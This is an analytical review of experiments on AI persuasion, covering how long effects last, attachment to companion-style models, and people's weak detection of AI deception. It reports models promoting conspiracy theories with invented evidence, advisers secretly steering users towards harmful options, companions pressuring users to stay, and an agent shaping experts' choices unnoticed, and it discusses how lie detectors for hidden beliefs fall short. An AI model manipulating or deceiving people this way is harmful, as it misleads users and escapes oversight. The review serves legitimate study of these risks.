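All four experiments used typed conversation, which suits AI. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a debater who could talk for 95 seconds would say about 240 words, close to AI's 294. A spoken AI would also have to slow to a pace that listeners can follow. If throughput explains AI's lead, the lead should shrink in speech and might disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in voice, video or face-to-face conversation, but they point to earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and sympathetic listening added nothing. Those studies tested presence and rapport, not how fast each side could deliver arguments.

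The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, and the canvassers could not use the doorstep setting, uniform and eye contact they had learned to rely on. A friend, doctor or union representative can persuade with a few words because the listener already trusts them. The experiments do not show whether AI would beat someone like that, even in text.

Finally, the participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to discuss politics, so they were probably unusually willing to read 300-word replies. AI's advantage over the debaters seems to depend on people reading replies that long.

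## Repeated contact: what accumulates and what fades

A person can absorb only a limited number of claims in 14 minutes, but an AI system can resume the argument every day afterwards. Most persuasion experiments measure opinion immediately after one conversation. Models that look equally persuasive at that point might differ over months, and people who resist one conversation might be persuaded after ten. Both possibilities depend on retention, the share of an immediate persuasive effect that remains later.

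### How much of an effect survives

In the first experiment of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again a month after they talked with GPT-4o. The first chat retained 36% of its immediate effect, and the second retained 42%.

The comparison with expert persuaders has a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the three experiments on British policy. About seven in ten (2,782 people) rated the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversation.

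| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

AI was still ahead by 1.5 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The difference in retention is less certain than the table suggests, because the ranges overlap. Dividing the follow-up intervals by the immediate effects gives roughly 3 to 26% retention for AI and anything up to 26% for people.

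Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that change without much thought tend to change back. They found no sign of faster fading in the follow-up. That result also makes it less likely that participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep doing that for months.

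Opinions seem to revert quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only 1% would remain after five months, or about 0.1 of AI's original 12.9 percentage points. The estimate of 1.9 points is well above that, although the two studies used different models and issues.

Claude's lead over human canvassers in the charity experiment was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude gave 1.4 percentage points more than those who had talked with a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so any remaining lead was probably less than half the original one. Such fading hardly matters for one-off acts, because the charity keeps the first donation and a vote counts even if the voter has second thoughts a month later. A persuader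 who can choose when to seek such an act needs only the immediate effect.

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions about policy. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that GPT-4's effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted two months. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are similar models, so the contrast with the *Science* study probably has more to do with the kind of belief than with the model. Someone who has learned why a piece of supposed evidence is wrong can remember the reason, while someone who has shifted on the pension age still has the newspapers, friends and interests that produced the original opinion. No experiment has compared the two kinds of belief under the same conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

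Decay also makes scaling curves harder to read. Detecting a 1 pp gap between two models on the day of exposure takes about 6,300 people per model. If 40% of each effect remains a month later, the gap shrinks to 0.4 pp and detecting it takes about 39,000 people per model. If only 14% remains, it takes about 320,000. A curve drawn from delayed measurements would therefore look flatter than one drawn from same-day measurements, even if the better model kept its full relative lead.

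### What many conversations could add up to

Suppose that each conversation moves a person by e points, and that a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. Then

shift after this conversation = e + r × (shift after the previous one)

With e = 10 and r = 0.4, close to what survived a month in the *Science* study, monthly conversations produce shifts of 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 pp. Each increase is 0.4 times the one before, so the total approaches a limit:

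peak = e / (1 − r) = 10 / 0.6 = 16.7 pp

Just before each new conversation, the shift has fallen to 6.7 percentage points. On these assumptions, years of monthly conversations produce a shift only two-thirds larger than a single conversation does, and the second conversation accounts for most of the increase.

This calculation assumes that a person who has already moved by 14 points will move as readily as someone who has not moved at all. A second version drops that assumption. Let 40 pp be the furthest that anyone will go, and let each conversation close a quarter of the remaining gap. The first conversation still adds 10 points, but later ones have less left to work on:

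shift after this conversation = 10 + 0.75 × r × (shift after the previous one)

With r = 0.4, the peak is 10 / (1 − 0.3) = 14.3 pp.

More frequent contact leaves less time for forgetting. If opinions drifted back at a constant rate and 40% of a change remained after a month, about 80% would remain after a week and 97% after a day.

| Time between conversations | Share that survives | Peak if shifts simply add | Peak if each closes a quarter of the gap to 40 pp |
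|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.40 | 16.7 pp | 14.3 pp |
| A week | 0.80 | 50 pp | 25 pp |
| A day | 0.97 | 333 pp | 36.7 pp |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has established that shifts add up in either way, and simple addition must fail at some frequency because it produces a shift of 333 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. Opinions also seem to drift back fastest at the start, which would make the true weekly and daily shares lower than those in the table.

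The two versions can have opposite effects on a scaling curve. Suppose a better model moves people by 11 points in a first conversation and a weaker one moves them by 10. If shifts add, the better model's 1 pp lead grows to 1.7 pp with monthly contact and 5 pp with weekly contact. If each conversation closes part of a gap, the lead is about 1.2 pp with monthly or weekly contact but only 0.4 pp with daily contact, because both models have already moved people almost as far as they will go. Repeated contact could therefore make a difference between models easier or harder to detect than it is in a single session.

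If the 14% of the effect that remained at the long follow-up never fades, each 10-point shift leaves 1.4 points permanently, and twelve conversations would leave nearly 17 points. If these remainders simply add up, the total would keep rising with further conversations until it reached the end of the scale or the limit of what the person would accept.

Both formulas also leave out the content of the conversations. A second conversation on the same issue may add less than the first because it repeats arguments the person has already heard. Or it may remind them of arguments they had begun to forget, so that the effect fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or compound them.

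The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes close to directly testing repeated contact, but it involved little repetition. Over the eight weeks, the average participant in the stealth group had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. More than half had none, and the rest averaged 2.7. The small effect found in the experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ten or twenty such conversations would do.

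*Talk2AI* (2026) has data better suited to the question. It followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversation with AI and measured persuasion after each one. The paper criticises earlier work for often treating attitude change as a single end-point.

### Learning to discount the persuader

Repetition can also work against a persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 708 people take a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more for persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human partners.

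Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders became neither more nor less persuasive over the quiz. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the human persuaders from the first and lost about 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the end of the quiz.

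Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. On these, agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question. When Claude argued for the right answer, agreement fell by less than half a point per question, and the decline was not statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that people noticed the model arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Agreement with Claude was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. A drop could occur without any learning, because well-informed quiz takers would have more of these experiences and would also be harder to mislead later. But agreement with human partners should then drop too, and it barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

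Claude's style may have helped people notice. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase and rhetorical patterns, and it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for people. Readers who recognise a persuasive tactic tend to resist it.

This receiver limit grows stronger with contact, but it may apply only to a clumsy deceiver. The study had the persuader argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A system that was right on nine questions and misleading on the tenth would give people little reason for suspicion and might gain their trust along the way. Policy arguments also seldom have a correct answer that would expose the persuader. And the quiz lasted one session with a new question each time, so it shows how trust in a persuader changes, not whether ten attempts to change one opinion have a cumulative effect.

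The quiz shows how much a result can depend on when researchers measure it. A one-question test would have put Claude's lead at 13 points, but the lead averaged under 8 points over ten questions.

### Four weeks with a companion-like model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on long-term contact, which measured how people came to feel about an AI system. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of a Llama model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal calculations. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed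 a personal interest in the user.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each talked with one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had only one conversation.

#### Appeal narrowed while attachment grew

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage.

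Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 2 points a week in every group, somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steady build-up. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them declined.

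For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while liking fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that the warm versions produced one more case of this pattern for every 23 people than the cold versions did. They also estimate one additional case for every 11 people who talked about personal matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

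#### Saying goodbye

Ratings take little effort to give, so Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose at the end between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After four weeks of daily use, 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times those after a single conversation, which implies a rate of about 28% in the one-conversation trial.

The two groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials, so the difference may not be entirely due to longer contact. A goodbye can also be politeness. On average, the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Still, people who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who did not (66 points versus 36), which suggests that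 the choice reflected more than politeness.

#### More warmth and more memory

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderately warm version and were lower for the warmest. The steering vector barely changed the model's coherence, so the drop probably occurred because people accept only so much friendliness from a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored a little over halfway between the unsteered Llama and the most appealing version.

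Half the participants talked with a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. But it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, and little effect on attachment. Persuasion experiments have also found that personal profiles have small effects. This study extends that pattern to a month of contact, although it measured people's feelings rather than their opinions on an issue.

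#### A belief that one conversation did not change

Belief in AI consciousness seems to accumulate with repeated contact. After four weeks, people who had talked with a warm version of the AI were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious than people who had talked with a cold one. In the trial with one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

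But the groups differed in when they answered as well as in how much contact they had. Participants in the four-week trial answered at the end of their last session, while the others answered about a month after their only session. A single conversation might have produced a similar shift that had faded by then. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to question both groups right after their last session and again a month later.

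### How attachment could help a persuader

Someone who has grown attached to an AI system may tell it more, and the system can use that information to choose its arguments. They may also scrutinize its advice less, as they would a friend's, and come back more often, which gives it more opportunities to persuade them. The four-week trial addressed all three effects, mostly through participants' own reports.

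| Route | Result for warm versions compared with cold ones | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Comfort with sharing personal thoughts was 2.5 points higher | Whether a persuader can use what people reveal |
| Compliance | Reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice, was 2.7 points higher | Whether people would follow advice that they would otherwise reject |
| Return visits | Intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher | How often people return when nobody pays them |

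The subject of conversation affected reliance and comfort with disclosure more than the model's manner did. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in disclosure more than doubled, from 4 to 9 points. Comfort with disclosure was high across all groups, averaging 68 out of 100, so users could reveal a good deal about themselves even to a cold model.

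None of these results shows that attachment makes people easier to persuade. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a position, and Kirk and colleagues measured support for it before and after. But their main results concern feelings towards the AI. Participants also chose their topics from a list of 25, so the trial was not designed to have the AI argue for one opinion for a month. A direct test would randomly assign people to a warm or a cold model for several weeks, then have both models argue for the same unfamiliar policy with the same facts.

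The word "attachment" may also be too strong. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of showing psychological attachment in the full sense or a behavioural addiction. A persuader may not need either, because a habit of asking the same system for advice would be enough to bring people back.

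Companies that sell AI companions have a commercial reason to encourage that habit, whereas the four-week trial fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) collected diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship to become more intense. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but such designs directly affect the time between conversations. In the accumulation formulas, shortening that time raises r, so the total shift could grow even if the model argues no better.

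## Deception and hidden influence when people detect little

Deception tests can show a floor effect because people already catch so few lies that a better liar can lower the detection rate only slightly.

### Close to chance from the start

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

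Because of this truth bias, the score depends on what share of the statements are true. If nine in ten were true, the same judges would score about 60% without being any better at catching lies.

Signal detection theory separates skill from bias. Suppose that each statement gives the listener some impression of dishonesty, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for truths and one for lies. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). For an unbiased judge who hears equal numbers of truths and lies,

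accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

| d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 52% |

In each row, the detectable difference between lies and truths is half that in the row above. The first halving lowers the judge's accuracy by 13 points and the last by only 2. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply a d′ of about 0.2, so people start near the bottom of the table.

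Differences this small are hard to measure. Telling an accuracy of 53% from 50%, with the usual 5% test and 80% power, takes

n = (2.80 × 50 / 3)² ≈ 2,200 judgements

Comparing two models is harder still. If people detect one model's lies with 54% accuracy and the other's with 52%, a study needs about 9,800 judgements for each model to find that difference, and more if each person makes many of them.

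Accuracy can fall below 50% only if lies look more honest than truths and judges keep trusting that misleading impression. If a liar only removes every clue, people have to guess, and their accuracy is 50%.

### Clues that people overlook

A score near 50% could mean that the liar left no clues or that the judge missed them. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) attributes people's poor record to both weak clues and mistaken ideas about which clues matter. Giving the same conversations to a different judge can help separate these causes. If the second judge does much better, the conversations must have contained information that people missed.

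The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared people with AI models in a guessing game, covered in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Across 5,060 conversations, people guessed correctly 53% of the time. The best of 35 AI models reached about 57%, and a model with extra training for the task reached up to 74%.

With one guess per conversation, the margin of error on the human score is about 1.4 points, so people did slightly better than chance. By the formula above, their 53% corresponds to a d′ of 0.15, and the specially trained model's 74% corresponds to a d′ of 1.29, more than eight times as high. The transcripts contained information that people missed, so their low score reflected a receiver limit.

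That limit may apply only to people without practice. Training can teach a model the patterns of one game, and people might also improve if someone told them after each round whether they had been right. The best general-purpose model's 57% is a fairer comparison with an unpractised person, although it is the highest of 35 results, so luck may have raised it.

The *RogueAI* game showed a similar gap. Players spotted the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, while a simple statistical classifier using only surface features of the agents' replies spotted it 75.6% of the time. According to *RogueAI*, the signal in the replies was recoverable but "not the one that players are looking for".

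People may know more about lying than their detection scores suggest. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, people and a language model rewrote statements to fool a trained classifier. The model was better at making lies look truthful. Only people succeeded in making true statements look deceptive, and they did it by adding the cues that theories of deception predict. Yet people generally make little use of these cues when judging whether a statement is deceptive.

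### Human or machine?

Other tests ask people to detect an AI system posing as a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona instruction, they picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time, so testing the model only that way would have underestimated its ability to pass as a person.

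Longer questioning may help people detect an AI. Temtsin and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, set no time limit, and all but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly. But GPT-4-Turbo was an older model and the experiment was small, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

Experience with AI writing tools helps people detect AI-generated text, at least in articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. An article gives a reader more text to examine than a five-minute chat does, and its author cannot adapt when the reader becomes suspicious.

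People can also ask whether they are talking to a machine. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, based on how real users ask the question in five languages. An honest answer ends the deception however humanlike the system is, so a scaling curve for this kind of deception depends on how often the model lies when asked as well as on its skill.

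### False claims rarely raise suspicion

Detecting lies is probably even harder for people who are not looking for them. After the conversations in the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in their answers (a correlation of 0.05).

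People's sense of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones, and persuasion was linked about equally to both. Mistakes in the fact-checking would weaken the measured link between inaccuracy and suspicion, and an inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a lie. Still, a model could become much less truthful while people felt deceived hardly any more often.

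#### Promoting conspiracy theories

Measuring how much people's beliefs change can reveal differences that measuring their suspicion does not. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with a model that argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

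| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the effects in favour of a theory and against it did not differ significantly in size. People in the first experiment started at an average of 55, so they had similar room to move either way.

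The participants gave little sign of noticing that GPT-4o was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and rated the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after GPT-4o had argued for the theory. One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so arguments for those theories fit their own views.

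Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the promotion effect by about two-thirds. In 15% of those conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was still smaller, at 64% of the standard version's.

Some of the effect remained because true statements can mislead. GPT-4o could emphasize suspicious-looking facts and leave out their context, a tactic called paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. A person who checked each claim in such a conversation would find few lies.

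Corrections worked well. After GPT-4o had misled participants, Costello and colleagues told them so and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails (the idea that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed on purpose) rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. People could clearly use the truth once they had it, but in these experiments they received it within minutes, along with an admission that the AI had misled them.

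#### Differences between newer models

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

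Three of the four models raised belief by more than the standard GPT-4o had. The comparison is rough because the experiments recruited people separately and differed in some of their tasks, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o had reached the limit of what a misleading model can do. Claude had the largest effect, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. Ranking these three models by their share of false claims would nearly reverse their order by effect.

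GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so its score reflects its compliance rather than its ability. On a scaling curve, that score would look like a sharp drop in ability. Further training to make the model comply might produce a very different result.

The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it. It rose by about 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it, but that rise was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they believe in private. A test based only on posts would have made the misleading models look weak.

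### Advisers with a hidden aim

An adviser can also steer someone towards a bad choice without attracting suspicion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI adviser about imaginary financial or emotional problems. These included choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a close friend (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Each problem had one good option and three worse ones, such as a product that did not exist or one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

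Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. One adviser tried to help, one had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option: financial | Switched to a harmful option: emotional | Mentioned signs of hidden influence: financial | Mentioned signs of hidden influence: emotional |
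|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The abstract of the 2025 version gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the gap is large either way. Between 76% and 87% of people called the manipulative advisers helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask people directly about ulterior motives, so some may have had doubts they didn't mention.

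The list of tactics seems to have made no difference to people's choices, but each adviser handled only about 117 decisions in each domain. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 13 points, enough to hide a sizeable benefit from the tactics. Participants in the financial domain mentioned hidden influence about twice as often when the adviser used tactics. This might have cancelled some of any benefit, but the increase amounts to only six people, with about 39 in each group.

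The problems were also imaginary. Someone spending their own money might look up the fitness tracker before buying it and find that it did not exist.

### Experts and an agent's preferences

Influence can go unnoticed even when nobody lies. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic with 50 professionals trained in working out causes from data. Each used an AI coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

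The work required four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

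In the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices also influenced that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four decisions alone predicted 82% of final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

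When the participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were convinced or just went along. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The study was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

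The result is still a problem for human oversight, because no lie detector would have found anything. The researchers detected the influence only because they had randomised the agent's preferences and could compare choices under each. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

This measure also has little room to rise. If people already follow the agent 86% of the time, a more persuasive agent can raise that by at most 14 percentage points, so the curve would soon flatten even if agents kept getting better. There would be more room if the experts started with strong opposing views on the decisions being tested.

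### Measures that still register change

Researchers can avoid the floor at 50% by recording more than whether each judgement was right.

#### Time to detection

One option is to let people keep asking questions and record how long they take to identify the deceiver. Suppose that each exchange provides a fresh clue with the same d′, and that the judge combines all the clues perfectly. After n exchanges, the total signal is d′ × √n, and reaching 75% accuracy takes

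n = (1.35 / d′)²

That is about 45 exchanges when d′ is 0.2 and about 180 when it is 0.1. The deceiver with the lower d′ reduces accuracy on a single judgement by only 2 points but takes four times as many exchanges to detect.

Real judges will fall short of this. Someone who looks for the wrong clue may never catch the deceiver, however long the conversation lasts. In *Looking Into The Past* (2026), which used a game with hidden roles, adding the earlier dialogue helped a large language model detect deceptive messages but did not help older kinds of classifier.

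#### Confidence

Two deceivers can fool people equally often but leave them more confident in one case than in the other. Suppose people are right 52% of the time with both, but feel 55% sure of their answers with the first and 85% sure with the second. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so 0 is perfect. It is 0.25 with the first deceiver and 0.36 with the second. The second is more dangerous because people who feel sure are less likely to check.

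#### Losses

An experiment can also measure how much money people lose to deception. If people catch two dishonest advisers equally often, but lose an average of £2 to one and £20 to the other, a detection score would treat the two as equal. Losses are capped at the amount at stake, but researchers can set the stakes high enough to leave room for larger losses. Researchers cannot ethically let participants lose their savings, so they have to provide the money themselves, and people may guard it less carefully than their own.

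#### Judges with help

When a tool raises people's accuracy above chance, a better deceiver can lower it again. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four automated lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One detector used the model's written reasoning, and the others used its internal calculations or the probabilities it assigned to words. When the researchers prompted the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, a trend that people's near-chance scores do not show.

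The detectors did much worse on 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only the detector that used the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths) of 82%. That figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

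When judges use a detector, the curve therefore depends on the detector as well as the model trying to deceive them. If researchers upgrade the detector with each new generation of models, the judges' accuracy could stay level while both the detector and the models improve. To measure how the models' ability to deceive is changing, researchers would have to test every model against the same detector, and replace it once its accuracy approaches 50%.

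## Attention and reach outside experiments

In almost every experiment on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to read what the AI writes. Outside experiments, a campaign, advertiser or fraudster has to get people's attention first, and most people never give it. Scaling curves from experiments don't measure this human limit, which can keep real-world influence small even as models become more persuasive.

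### What payment removes

People have to notice a message before it can persuade them. To recruit for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, and they paid participants to use an AI assistant. Only 4,423 people enrolled, about 1 in 1,100.

People who notice a message must then choose to engage with it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. A partner at a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns gave a similar figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that the firm's 2.5 million messages had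 led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%.

Trust is also harder to win outside a study. A woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that she had "no idea who's on the other side". Volunteers in a university survey have less reason to worry about who is messaging them. They may also keep reading despite doubts that might lead them to close the window at home. At the end of the eight-week experiment, some participants had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. They rated it as far more biased than a control group rated a neutral one, but it still changed their opinions.

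Laboratory participants usually hear one side and then give their opinion immediately. In an election, the other side replies, and if both campaigns use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. A changed opinion affects an election only if the person votes.

### Multiplying the steps

A simple product combines most of these limits:

population impact = people reached × share who engage × effect per engaged person × share retained

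Suppose one campaign invites a million people to a conversation as persuasive as the best in the expert-persuader study, and another sends a million people a short message.

| | Conversation | Short message |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1% | 50% |
| Effect per engaged person | 14 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Average effect on everyone contacted | 0.14 pp | 0.25 pp |

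The message has the larger average effect, although the conversation is 28 times as persuasive for anyone who completes it. The message's average effect remains larger if both effects fade at the same rate. The conversation would match the message's average effect if 1.8% of people completed it.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that differences in reach usually determine which content has more impact. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

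The product also shows why a scaling curve from a real campaign would look flat. If 1% of people engage, and a better model moves each of them by 15 pp instead of 14, the average effect over everyone contacted rises by only 0.01 pp. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, detecting that difference would take about 63 million people per model.

The steps affect each other. A longer, denser argument might raise the effect on people who finish it from 10 to 14 pp but cut the share who finish from 2% to 1%, which would lower the average effect from 0.20 to 0.14 pp. People who choose to talk politics with a chatbot are also probably more interested in politics than paid volunteers are, and such people tend to hold firmer views.

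#### Cost per vote

Chen and colleagues used their recruitment figures to estimate that each extra supporter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video advertisements, which makes AI look cheaper.

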